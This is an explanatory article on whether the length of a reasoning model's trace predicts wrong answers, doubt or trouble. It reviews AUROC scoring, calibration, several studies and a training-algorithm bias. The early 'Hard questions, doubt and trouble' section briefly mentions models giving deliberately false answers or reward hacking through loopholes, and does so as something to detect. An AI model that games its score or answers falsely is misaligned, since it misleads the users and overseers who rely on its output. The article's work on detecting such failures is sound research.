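# Reasoning Length and Effort as Signals of Model Uncertainty or Trouble

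## What is a reasoning trace, and how can its length be tested as a signal?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out extended working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace may be a few lines of division for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, or dozens of pages for a difficult proof. Its length also varies between attempts at the same question. Researchers have therefore tried to use long or erratic traces as a warning that an answer may be wrong, that an input may be unlike anything in training, or that a model may be cheating on its task.

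### Where traces come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the next step. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce 3,000 tokens of reasoning on one run and 8,000 on the next. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so trace length is a fair measure of how much computation the model did before it answered. It is a worse measure of effort in the stricter sense of the computation the answer required, because a model can settle on an answer early and keep writing.

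Researchers call step-by-step working of this kind a chain of thought. Ordinary language models could produce one on request before reasoning models existed, but reasoning models are trained differently. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to train them. The first is reinforcement learning on large sets of math and science problems. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program checks each final answer, and training shifts the model's probabilities toward the attempts that passed. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 (before a rescaling step). Training then makes the tokens in the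 right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The second way is imitation, in which developers collect traces from a model already trained by reinforcement learning and teach another model to write similar ones.

Reinforcement learning in this plain form rewards only the final answer and does not target any particular trace length. Traces still tend to grow longer during such training, a pattern for which Devic and colleagues cite several earlier studies. Developers who want to avoid the cost of longer traces can add a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the trace grows. Any link between length and correctness is therefore mostly a by-product of training for something else, so it needs an explanation and could change if the training changes.

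### Hard questions, doubt and trouble

Devic and colleagues suggest that a model might reason at greater length when it is uncertain, as it works through its uncertainty, and might give a short, direct response to a straightforward problem. But a trace can also be long simply because the question takes many steps. A model multiplying two twelve-digit numbers by hand, for example, has many steps to write out, but it can reach the right product without ever considering another answer.

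A model can be in doubt about a question that takes almost no reasoning. For example, it only needs to recall which of two obscure battles came first, but if its probabilities are split between them, the trace may go back and forth for pages. "Doubt" here means that the model would give different answers on repeated runs, or that it assigns a low probability to the answer it gave. It need not imply any feeling.

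Trouble is a looser category that covers anything beyond ordinary difficulty that a user would want to know about. The model may be stuck repeating itself, someone may have tampered with the prompt, the answer may be deliberately false, or the model may have engaged in reward hacking, which means earning its score through a loophole instead of doing the task. There is no general reason to expect trouble to lengthen a trace. A loophole can take less reasoning than the honest solution, and a model with a firm misconception can state it in a few lines.

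An experimenter has to measure difficulty, doubt and trouble separately. The share of attempts that fail roughly measures how hard a question is for a given model, and the spread of answers over repeated attempts roughly measures the model's doubt. Trouble usually needs a label from outside, such as a record of which prompts the experimenter altered. These categories overlap, since hard questions often leave a model in doubt, and wrong answers are common in both cases. So the finding that wrong answers tend to have longer traces does not by itself show which of the three is related to length.

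### What an outsider can see

Most of the research uses models whose weights anyone can download, so the researchers have the full trace and often the probability of every token. Users of the leading commercial models have much less. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can request a summary, and each response includes an exact count of the reasoning tokens, which may range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

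According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of a Claude model. A different model writes any summary that is returned, and recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a usage field that still counts the raw reasoning tokens, which make up 312 of the 348 output tokens in its sample response. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8, describes a similar arrangement, with summaries on request and a count of "thought" tokens.

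DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is more open and, in its *思考模式* ("Thinking mode"), returns the chain of thought as text in a field next to the answer. Mistral, a French developer, also returns the full reasoning of its Small and Medium models when the user asks for high effort.

| Developer | Reasoning text returned | Effort settings (not every model has all of them) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Summary, on request | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
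| Anthropic's *Effort* | Summary, on request for recent models | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| Google | Summary, on request | minimal, low, medium, high |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | low, high, max |
| Mistral | Full trace at high effort | none, high |

This makes length usable with more models than most signals. Counting hedges such as "maybe" or "wait" requires the text, and using token probabilities requires still more access, but a token count is available even where the developer hides everything else. The count has to be of the raw reasoning, because a summary can compress a long trace and a short one to about the same size.

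The effort settings in the table control how much a model reasons, and they are easy to confuse with the computation an answer required, which is also called effort. Anthropic describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower setting, Claude still reasons about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would at a higher one, and it may skip reasoning on an easy request. OpenAI's and Google's models also adapt the amount of reasoning to the task. The setting shifts the whole range of trace lengths up or down, and where a trace falls within that range still depends on the question.

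A test of length as a signal needs to hold the effort setting fixed. If half the runs come from a low setting and half from a high one, most of the longer traces will come from the high setting, where accuracy is probably better. Length may then look reassuring because of the setting rather than anything about the individual answers. Holding the setting fixed takes some care because defaults and the meaning of each label can change between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium where Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high, the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 do not produce the same amount of reasoning as those of Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's software silently runs a request for "medium" at high. A rule such as "distrust anything over 10,000 tokens" therefore applies only to one model at one setting.

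Output limits can also inflate the correlation between length and error. Reasoning tokens count toward the maximum that a user sets for a response, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any answer. If an experimenter marks such responses as wrong, the longest traces in the sample will all count as errors because of the cutoff.

### Scoring a signal with AUROC

Suppose a researcher has a set of answers, knows which are right, and has a trace length for each. A natural way to score the signal is to take every possible pair of one wrong and one right answer and ask how often the wrong one has the longer trace. That fraction is the AUROC (the name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", after an equivalent definition by way of a graph). With ties counting half,

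AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong trace is longer + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of wrong answers × number of right answers).

For example, a model might give three wrong answers with traces of 9,000, 7,000 and 4,000 tokens, and four right ones with traces of 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 12 pairs. The 9,000-token trace is longer than all four right ones, the 7,000-token trace is longer than three, and the 4,000-token trace is longer than two. The wrong answer therefore has the longer trace in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A signal with no information scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A score well below 0.5 means that length is still informative, but wrong answers tend to have shorter traces.

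AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so doubling every length or taking its logarithm leaves the score at 0.75. Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC partly for this reason, because it lets them compare quantities that have no common scale, such as token counts and confidence expressed in words. They don't first have to decide whether "very likely" means 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, which makes it useful for comparing data sets, but it can be misleading in practice. Suppose a user distrusts every trace over 6,000 tokens. Among the seven answers above, this rule flags three, two of which are wrong. Now suppose the rule still flags two-thirds of wrong answers and a quarter of right ones, but only 1% of answers are wrong. Among 10,000 answers, it flags about 67 wrong ones and 2,475 right ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged answers are wrong, even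 though the AUROC could still be 0.75.

### Pooled and within-problem scores

The AUROC depends on which pairs are compared as well as on the formula. For example, a model might attempt an easy problem and a hard one ten times each. Every attempt at the easy problem takes 1,000 tokens, and nine are right. Every attempt at the hard problem takes 10,000 tokens, and one is right. Pooling all twenty attempts gives ten wrong and ten right answers, which form 100 wrong-right pairs. The wrong trace is longer in 81 pairs, the two are equally long in 18, and the right trace is longer in one. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

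Within each problem, however, all traces have the same length, so length cannot distinguish right attempts from wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. The 0.90 arises only because the hard problem has both longer traces and more failures.

Within-problem AUROC avoids this by comparing only attempts at the same problem, then averaging over problems. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They drew 128 attempts per problem from four reasoning models and 64 from a fifth, and averaged over the problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt. This can be a demanding test. When they asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, the within-problem AUROC of those numbers ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 over twenty combinations of model and benchmark, mostly close to chance.

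The within-problem measure requires many attempts at each problem, so an experiment with a single answer to each question cannot produce it. It also excludes problems that a model always solves or never solves, so the result describes only problems of intermediate difficulty.

The pooled figure is still useful for some purposes. If someone has one answer to each of a thousand different questions and wants to know which fifty to check by hand, a signal that only picks out the hard questions helps, because most of the errors are there. That signal doesn't help someone choose the best of fifty attempts at one question. Iwase and colleagues face this second problem, since their method takes a weighted vote among attempts at the same problem. Following earlier work by Taubenfeld and colleagues, they argue that only discrimination within a problem predicts whether the weights will improve on a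 plain majority vote. A claim that trace length measures doubt rather than difficulty also depends mainly on the within-problem figure.

### Calibration

Ranking answers well is different from assigning them the right probabilities. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

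Devic and colleagues point out that a model can score well on this measure even when its confidence reports are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The opposite can also happen. A model that reports 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are wrong, those percentages greatly overstate its accuracy.

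A trace length, such as 7,000 tokens, is not a probability, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone converts it into one. Converting a length into a statement like "60% likely to be right" requires a sample of answers already marked right or wrong, and the conversion holds only for the model, effort setting and mix of questions in that sample. Calibration may not matter much for choosing among attempts. Iwase and colleagues cite results from Taubenfeld and colleagues in which the best-calibrated confidence source, a simple two-way verbal rating, improved weighted voting the least. The source that improved it most, the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked to rate its own answer, was only moderately calibrated.

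## Do longer traces go with wrong answers?

Longer traces go with wrong answers in most tests, but the strength of the link depends a good deal on the task and the model. Alexandros Dimakis pointed out in a 2025 post on X that reasoning models, particularly DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer traces for wrong answers than for right ones. Devic and colleagues list four later studies that confirmed the pattern, including *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* by Marjanović and colleagues. However, a difference in average length is little help in deciding how far to trust a particular answer, because the lengths for right and wrong answers may overlap almost completely. Other researchers have therefore used AUROC to measure how well length separates right answers from wrong ones, or looked at how accuracy changes from the shortest traces to the longest.

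### Length compared with stated confidence

Another way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to ask it how confident it is, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Devic and colleagues compared this with trace length on four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Three learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, Skywork-OR1, was trained the same way and then with reinforcement learning. Because the models share an ancestor, the researchers could run the same tests on an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B to see what the reasoning training had changed.

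The questions came from ten datasets, 1,000 from each. They cover medical exams, school science, trivia and graduate-level material from many disciplines, but fairly little mathematics. Eight of the datasets are multiple choice, while TriviaQA and NonambigQA require a short answer in the model's own words. Each model answered each question once under each of three prompts. Under one prompt, the model had to give its confidence as a phrase such as "highly likely". Under another, it had to give a number from 0 to 100, and under the last, five candidate answers with a number for each. Because each model gave only one answer per question and prompt, these are pooled AUROCs.

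The table gives each model's average over the ten datasets and three prompts.

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Sum of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |

When one of OpenThinker2's wrong answers is paired with one of its right answers, the wrong answer has the longer trace about three times out of four. Overall, length does about as well as stated confidence, but the comparison depends on the prompt. When the models expressed confidence in phrases, length was the better signal for all four reasoning models. Under each of the other two prompts, where they gave numbers, stated confidence was better for three of the four.

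For the last column, Devic and colleagues rescaled both signals within each dataset to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then added them, with length counting against the answer. This needs a batch of responses to compute the averages, but no answer key. The sum beat both individual signals in 110 of 120 cases (four reasoning models, ten datasets and three prompts), and most of the exceptions are on two datasets, NonambigQA and Folktexts. The gain is modest, roughly 1 to 4 points of AUROC over the better single signal in each model's averages. Still, it means that length adds information that stated confidence doesn't provide. For OpenThinker2, length helped predict correctness even among answers with the same stated confidence.

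Length is still a useful signal when the prompt doesn't ask for confidence. For three of the 32B models, the average AUROC of length changed by half a point or less when the prompt requested only an answer. A user who already receives a token count can therefore learn roughly as much from it as from asking the model how confident it is, at least on questions like these.

Length does worse on some datasets than the averages suggest. Under the numeric prompt, it scores between 0.72 and 0.82 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that the reasoning models get about 90% right. On SuperGPQA, a much harder set where they get less than half right, it scores between 0.57 and 0.60. Devic and colleagues observe that both length and stated confidence tend to become less useful as accuracy falls. Length is also weak for some models on Folktexts, where the task is to judge from a description based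 on US census data whether a person's income is above a threshold. Two people with the same description can have different incomes, so a model can reason correctly and still be wrong.

Results were weaker for two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters. Length's average score for these models ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 depending on the prompt, and on SuperGPQA length was close to useless for both (0.49 to 0.53). The relationship can reverse in models without reasoning training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NonambigQA, length scored 0.42 and 0.44 under two of the prompts, which means longer responses were more often right, but 0.65 under the third.

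The researchers cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, which can make length look more informative than it is. In a separate run with twice the limit and more randomness in the sampling, the average length scores were 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.693 for Skywork-OR1. These are only about two points below the figures in the table, so the cutoff probably accounts for little of the result.

### Higher scores on mathematics

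Devic and colleagues concluded from the low score for ordinary Qwen2.5 that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that using a different set of tasks. The study counts eight models. Four are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each counted once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, so that only the reasoning changes and the weights stay the same. The other four are two sizes of Olmo-3-Think, which are also reasoning models, and two sizes of Gemma-3, which never had reasoning training.

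Every model attempted 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples across all models. The problems come from five benchmarks. Three of them, MATH-500 and the American competitions AMC and AIME, have open-ended math problems. The other two are multiple choice. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with ten options.

The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the mathematics benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. The mathematics range is far above the averages in the table.

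On MATH-500, length predicted wrong answers about equally well for reasoning models and other models. The AUROCs averaged 0.872 and 0.878 respectively, and the highest, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning mode. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link, and counts this as a failed prediction. For models without a reasoning mode, length means the length of the whole response. These models still write out their working, averaging roughly 800 to 1,200 tokens on MATH-500, so the length has room to vary.

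The comparison within the same weights fits Devic and colleagues' claim slightly better. Turning reasoning on raised the length score from 0.838 to 0.868 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.854 to 0.865 for Qwen3-32B. Reasoning may help a little, but two small differences on one benchmark are weak evidence. Length is informative even without reasoning, since 0.838 is already higher than any average that Devic and colleagues report.

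How the researchers graded answers could also affect these comparisons. Santilli and colleagues, cited by Althoubi, showed that if a grader makes different mistakes on long responses than on short ones, length can seem to predict wrong answers when it is actually predicting the grader's mistakes. Althoubi avoids most of this problem by requiring an exact match with a number or an option letter. Devic and colleagues used another language model as a judge, which leaves more room for such mistakes, although on most of their datasets the judge only had to recognize the chosen option.

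Exact matching can also distort the results. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-3-12B gave a computed value instead of an option letter in 7% of its attempts, and the grader marked those responses wrong. Because they also tended to be long, they made length look like a better predictor of wrong answers on multiple choice than it is, so the real gap between the two kinds of benchmark may be wider than the reported one.

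Cutoffs also affect part of the mathematics result. The limit was a generous 32,768 tokens, but Olmo-3-Think-7B hit it on 11% of its AIME attempts. The model got 29% of its AIME attempts wrong, including about 9% that produced no answer, so missing answers make up nearly a third of its errors there. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of attempts hit the limit for any model, and missing answers make up only about a tenth of the reasoning models' errors, so the MATH-500 scores are more trustworthy.

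### Answer format or type of question

Althoubi argues that both sets of results are correct and that they differ because of the answer format. In open-ended mathematics, length varies widely and rises with the difficulty of the problem. In the knowledge and multiple-choice questions that Devic and colleagues used, Althoubi argues, length barely varies, so it carries less information.

Multiple choice also allows lucky guesses, and these put a ceiling on the AUROC of any signal that comes from the model's own output. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance of guessing right is c, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c) / (1 − c). A perfect signal could rank every known answer above every wrong one. It couldn't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, because the model did the same thing in both cases, so those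 pairs come out right only half the time. The highest possible score is therefore

ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a,

where K/a is the share of right answers that the model knew and (1 − K)c/a is the share that it guessed.

Gemma-3-12B has an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, where c is 0.25, so K is 0.181. The model therefore knew only 47% of the answers it got right and guessed the other 53%. The ceiling is 0.47 + ½ × 0.53, or about 0.735, so a signal that scores 0.7 on this model would look mediocre but be close to the best possible.

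But guessing explains much less for stronger models. By the same formula, the ceiling for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on is 0.927 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.992 on MMLU-Pro. No model's length score on multiple choice went above 0.798, so most of the gap must have another cause.

The mix of difficulty in each benchmark may explain why trace length is more closely related to correctness on MATH-500 than on GPQA-Diamond. MATH-500 runs from easy problems to hard competition problems, and a pooled AUROC can be higher simply because length separates the easy ones from the hard ones. GPQA-Diamond's questions are all difficult, so there is less variation in difficulty for length to reflect. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on averages more tokens on GPQA-Diamond (9,458) than on MATH-500 (5,251), but the extra tokens seem less closely related to whether the answer is right.

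Answer format alone doesn't explain all the evidence. In Devic and colleagues' tests with the numeric prompt, OpenThinker2's length scores were 0.84 and 0.73 on two free-answer datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and 0.82 and 0.78 on two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and MedQA. Devic and colleagues' averages fall within the multiple-choice range of 0.521 to 0.798, but their results for single datasets go up to 0.83 on MMLU and 0.85 on TriviaQA. Althoubi's statement that the range contains all their results is therefore true only of the averages.

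Stated confidence shows a similar pattern across tasks, which suggests the cause isn't specific to length. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked models for a confidence percentage along with each answer. The AUROC of DeepSeek-R1's confidence was 0.942 on AIME, 0.793 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.657 on SuperGPQA. It was also low, at 0.705, on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts and gives no answer options. The order was the same for Skywork's 32B model, except that SimpleQA came last, at 0.615.

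The more useful distinction may be between questions a model can work out and questions whose answers it has to recall. A model that has made an algebra mistake sometimes notices that its results don't agree and writes more. If it misremembers a date, more reasoning may not give it anything to check the date against. This is only a guess based on comparing different benchmarks. A direct test would give the same models the same mathematics problems with and without answer options, which neither Devic and colleagues nor Althoubi did.

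### Accuracy from the shortest traces to the longest

An AUROC is a single number, so it doesn't show whether errors build up gradually with length or appear mainly in the longest traces. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models each attempt 150 MATH-500 problems three times. They sorted each model's 450 traces by length and divided them into ten equal groups. The table shows the percentage of right answers in each group, rounded to whole numbers.

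| Model | Shortest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 62 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 51 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 | 84 | 80 | 93 | 80 | 73 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 76 | 69 | 84 |

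DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rises at first as its traces get longer, stays above 80% for most of the range, and then drops steeply. R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's traces, falls even more steeply at the end. Flagging the longest fifth of traces would catch 46% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 43% of R1-Distill-7B's, but only 27% of QwQ-32B's and 25% of Qwen3's. Flagging a fifth of the traces at random would catch about 20%.

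The rise at the start is less certain than the fall at the end. Each group contains only 45 traces, so R1's accuracies of 80% and 93% correspond to nine errors and three errors. A difference of ten points between neighboring groups could easily be due to chance, especially since the three attempts at a problem are likely to succeed or fail together.

The table in Zhai and colleagues' paper shows a larger effect of length than they describe. They call the effect weak for QwQ-32B and essentially absent for Qwen3, but Qwen3 is right on 94% of the traces in the three shortest groups and 76% of the rest. A short trace from Qwen3 is therefore a reason to trust its answer more, though an extremely long trace is no more likely to be wrong than an average one. The pattern is similar but milder for QwQ-32B, which is right on 84% of the traces in the shorter half and 71% in the longer half.

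Zhai and colleagues' explanation is that long traces mean different things in different models. When R1 or R1-Distill writes an unusually long trace, it is probably struggling with the problem. QwQ-32B and Qwen3 write long traces on most problems, and much of the extra text repeats or checks work that was already correct.

Another possible explanation is the output limit, which the paper gives as 8,192 tokens. Qwen3's longest group of traces averages 8,898 words, too many to fit, so the limit evidently didn't apply to its reasoning. The longest groups for R1 and R1-Distill average about 4,500 and 4,700 words. Mathematical text often needs several tokens for one "word", so many of those traces may have reached the limit before the model gave an answer. If so, the experiment's settings caused part of the collapse and part of the contrast between the two pairs of models. Zhai and colleagues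 don't report how many traces the limit cut short.

Hard problems also produce longer traces, and one of the paper's additional analyses partly controls for this. MATH-500 assigns each problem a difficulty level from 1 to 5. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the R1 traces that were no longer than the median for their level, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.6%, which implies about 72% for the longer half. Problems within a level still vary in difficulty, but trace length helped predict whether R1's answers were correct beyond what the level alone could predict.

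For a rough comparison with Althoubi, the counts behind the table imply AUROCs of about 0.69 for R1, 0.70 for R1-Distill, 0.60 for QwQ-32B and 0.63 for Qwen3, while Althoubi found 0.84 to 0.93 on the full MATH-500. The models differ, and Althoubi's reasoning models were more accurate, solving about 96% of the problems compared with 71% to 81% for those in the table. A fifth of R1's shortest traces, which average 141 words, count as wrong. Some of these may be correct answers in a form that the checker didn't recognize, which would lower the AUROC. Whatever the reason for the gap, an AUROC for trace length from one experiment is a poor guide to what another will find, even on the same benchmark.

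### Stated confidence falls as traces grow

Zeng and colleagues studied trace length on two sets of science questions, the 198 in GPQA-Diamond and a sample of 1,500 from SuperGPQA. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per response, so cutoffs are less likely to have affected the results. Longer traces generally went with lower accuracy, as in the *Thoughtology* study. The models also stated lower confidence after longer traces, and the drop was especially large in DeepSeek-R1.

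The two declines matched fairly well for traces under 10,000 tokens, where calibration error showed no clear trend. Beyond that length, the error grew modestly in the smaller models but stayed low in DeepSeek-R1, which wrote few traces that long. A long trace from a small model is therefore a reason to doubt both the answer and the model's confidence in it.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models may register internally that they are failing as a trace goes on. The result is consistent with that, but a model could also state lower confidence and write more when a question looks hard, without detecting anything wrong in its own attempt.

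An unusually long trace often comes with low stated confidence, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence that an answer is wrong. The combined score that Devic and colleagues tested does better than either signal alone, but only by a few points, which is about what one would expect since the signals share much of their information.

### Single answers and longer tasks

In all of these experiments, a model answered self-contained questions. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, such as editing a program, running its tests and reading the error messages. The length of its run depends on more than the model's reasoning. A large program takes more steps to search than a small one, and a failed test may lead to another round of edits even when the agent is making progress. Agents also usually have a limit on steps, time or cost, and the runs that reach it tend to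 be the longest and to fail. An AUROC of 0.75 on exam questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for agents. Measuring the AUROC for agents would require successful and failed runs of the same task, with a separate count of the runs that stopped at a limit.

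## Why do wrong answers take longer?

Researchers have tested several explanations. Hard questions may require more steps and also produce more errors. The training algorithm may encourage long wrong answers. An uncertain model may keep writing words such as "maybe" that reopen the question. A model may also keep writing because it hasn't found an answer yet. These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the pattern.

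### Hard questions

Devic and colleagues tested the role of difficulty on 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset in which a language model rated each problem's difficulty. They gave the problems to OpenThinker2-32B and computed the AUROC of trace length separately for each difficulty level. Length predicted correctness better than chance at every level, including the hardest. Traces for right answers also grew steadily longer as the problems got harder, so difficulty affects length, but it doesn't seem to be the only influence.

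But problems with the same rating still vary in difficulty, and that variation alone could link length to errors within a level. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty, such as experts' ratings or the time people need to solve a problem, might track length more closely.

Comparing attempts at the same problem avoids this objection. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) sampled ten attempts at each of 150 problems from five mathematics benchmarks, using R1-Distill models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. These gaps are large, since the 7B model's responses average about 7,400 tokens on AMC problems and 11,400 on AIME problems.

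Very long attempts can produce most of the average gap in length between wrong and right attempts, so the gap doesn't show how often a wrong attempt is longer. The paper's evaluations stop at 16,000 tokens. Suppose every attempt that finishes takes 6,000 tokens, right or wrong, but 55% of wrong attempts run to the limit. Wrong attempts would then average 11,500 tokens, 5,500 more than right ones, even though all the attempts that finish are the same length.

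Longer responses to the same problem can also be less accurate in larger models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and computed accuracy at each rank. Every rank contains the same questions, so difficulty can't explain a difference between ranks. On 200 logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid from clues, longer responses were less accurate than shorter ones for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

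Difficulty can still account for much of a pooled result. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) analyzes traces from six reasoning models on H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids. Its regression separates differences within a puzzle from differences between puzzles. When some models solved a puzzle and others failed, the successful traces were about 21% shorter. But the traces for a puzzle that every model solved would be about 70% shorter than those for a puzzle that none solved. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so the 21% figure comes from comparing different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. That figure also rests on few successes, since four of the models with the most usable answers solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles.

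### A bias in the training algorithm

GRPO, the algorithm that scores each attempt against its group's average, contains a step that could produce long wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed how. GRPO adds up a term for every token in a response and then divides the total by the number of tokens. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update, a response contributes

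(1 / L) × Σ (A × rₜ)

to the quantity that training tries to increase. Here L is the length in tokens, A is the advantage (the response's reward relative to its group, after rescaling), and rₜ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Each token therefore has a weight of A / L.

If half the attempts in a group are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a penalty of 0.001 per token, but a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens a penalty of only 0.0001 per token. Each token of a short right answer also gets a larger boost than each token of a long one. So training favors short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

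A model can't check the answer key while it writes, so it can't make an answer longer just because the answer is wrong. The bias toward longer wrong answers would have to act through text that is typical of failing attempts, such as two results that contradict each other.

There is good evidence that the bias lengthens responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method with similar weighting produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), hard training sets produce more wrong attempts, which pushes length up until the model can solve most of the problems. The bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula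 doesn't include it.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the response's length and doesn't rescale the advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both versions. Responses grew longer under both as the model improved, but under GRPO they kept growing after improvement had slowed. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

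Devic and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to test whether the bias explains why length predicts errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the harder levels of the MATH dataset, once with each algorithm, and compared the models after 192 steps. The table shows the AUROC of length. The second row is an average calculated from their results for the eight multiple-choice datasets.

| Datasets | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
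| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| Eight multiple-choice | 0.576 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| NonambigQA | 0.434 | 0.477 | 0.516 |
| TriviaQA | 0.538 | 0.643 | 0.683 |

Devic and colleagues conclude that length remains useful once the bias is gone. The averages support this in a narrow sense, since length was no worse a signal after Dr. GRPO than after GRPO. But it was a weak signal in both trained models, with an AUROC near 0.59, compared with averages between 0.67 and 0.75 for the four 32B reasoning models in their main experiment. On multiple choice, training with either algorithm raised the AUROC by less than two points. Most of the overall gain comes from the two free-answer datasets, and on NonambigQA training only moved length from misleading to roughly uninformative. The paper's histogram of the effect uses TriviaQA, where the gain was largest.

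The experiment shows that a small effect can appear without the bias. But neither training run reproduced the larger effect seen in fully trained reasoning models, so we can't tell from these runs how much the bias contributes to it. A longer run with a larger model would be a better test.

Skywork-OR1's wrong answers are much longer than its right ones on TriviaQA, even though its developers used a version of GRPO without the division by length. Devic and colleagues note that the model could have inherited this pattern from R1-Distill, its starting point, which had already learned to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. Skywork-OR1 is therefore not a clean test of whether the division by length makes wrong answers longer.

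Length also predicts errors in some models without reasoning training, which makes it less likely that the bias in reasoning training is the main cause. It predicted errors well for Gemma-3-27B in Althoubi's tests, and Wang found that on one of three tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote more when it was wrong. These cases don't rule out a training bias, because developers often use reinforcement learning on such models too.

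### Words that mark a fork

Devic and colleagues favor an explanation based on forking tokens, which are words that tend to appear where the text could have gone another way. They identify these words by entropy, a measure of how widely a model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × ln(p),

where the sum runs over the possible tokens and p is the probability of each. If one token has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is about 1.39.

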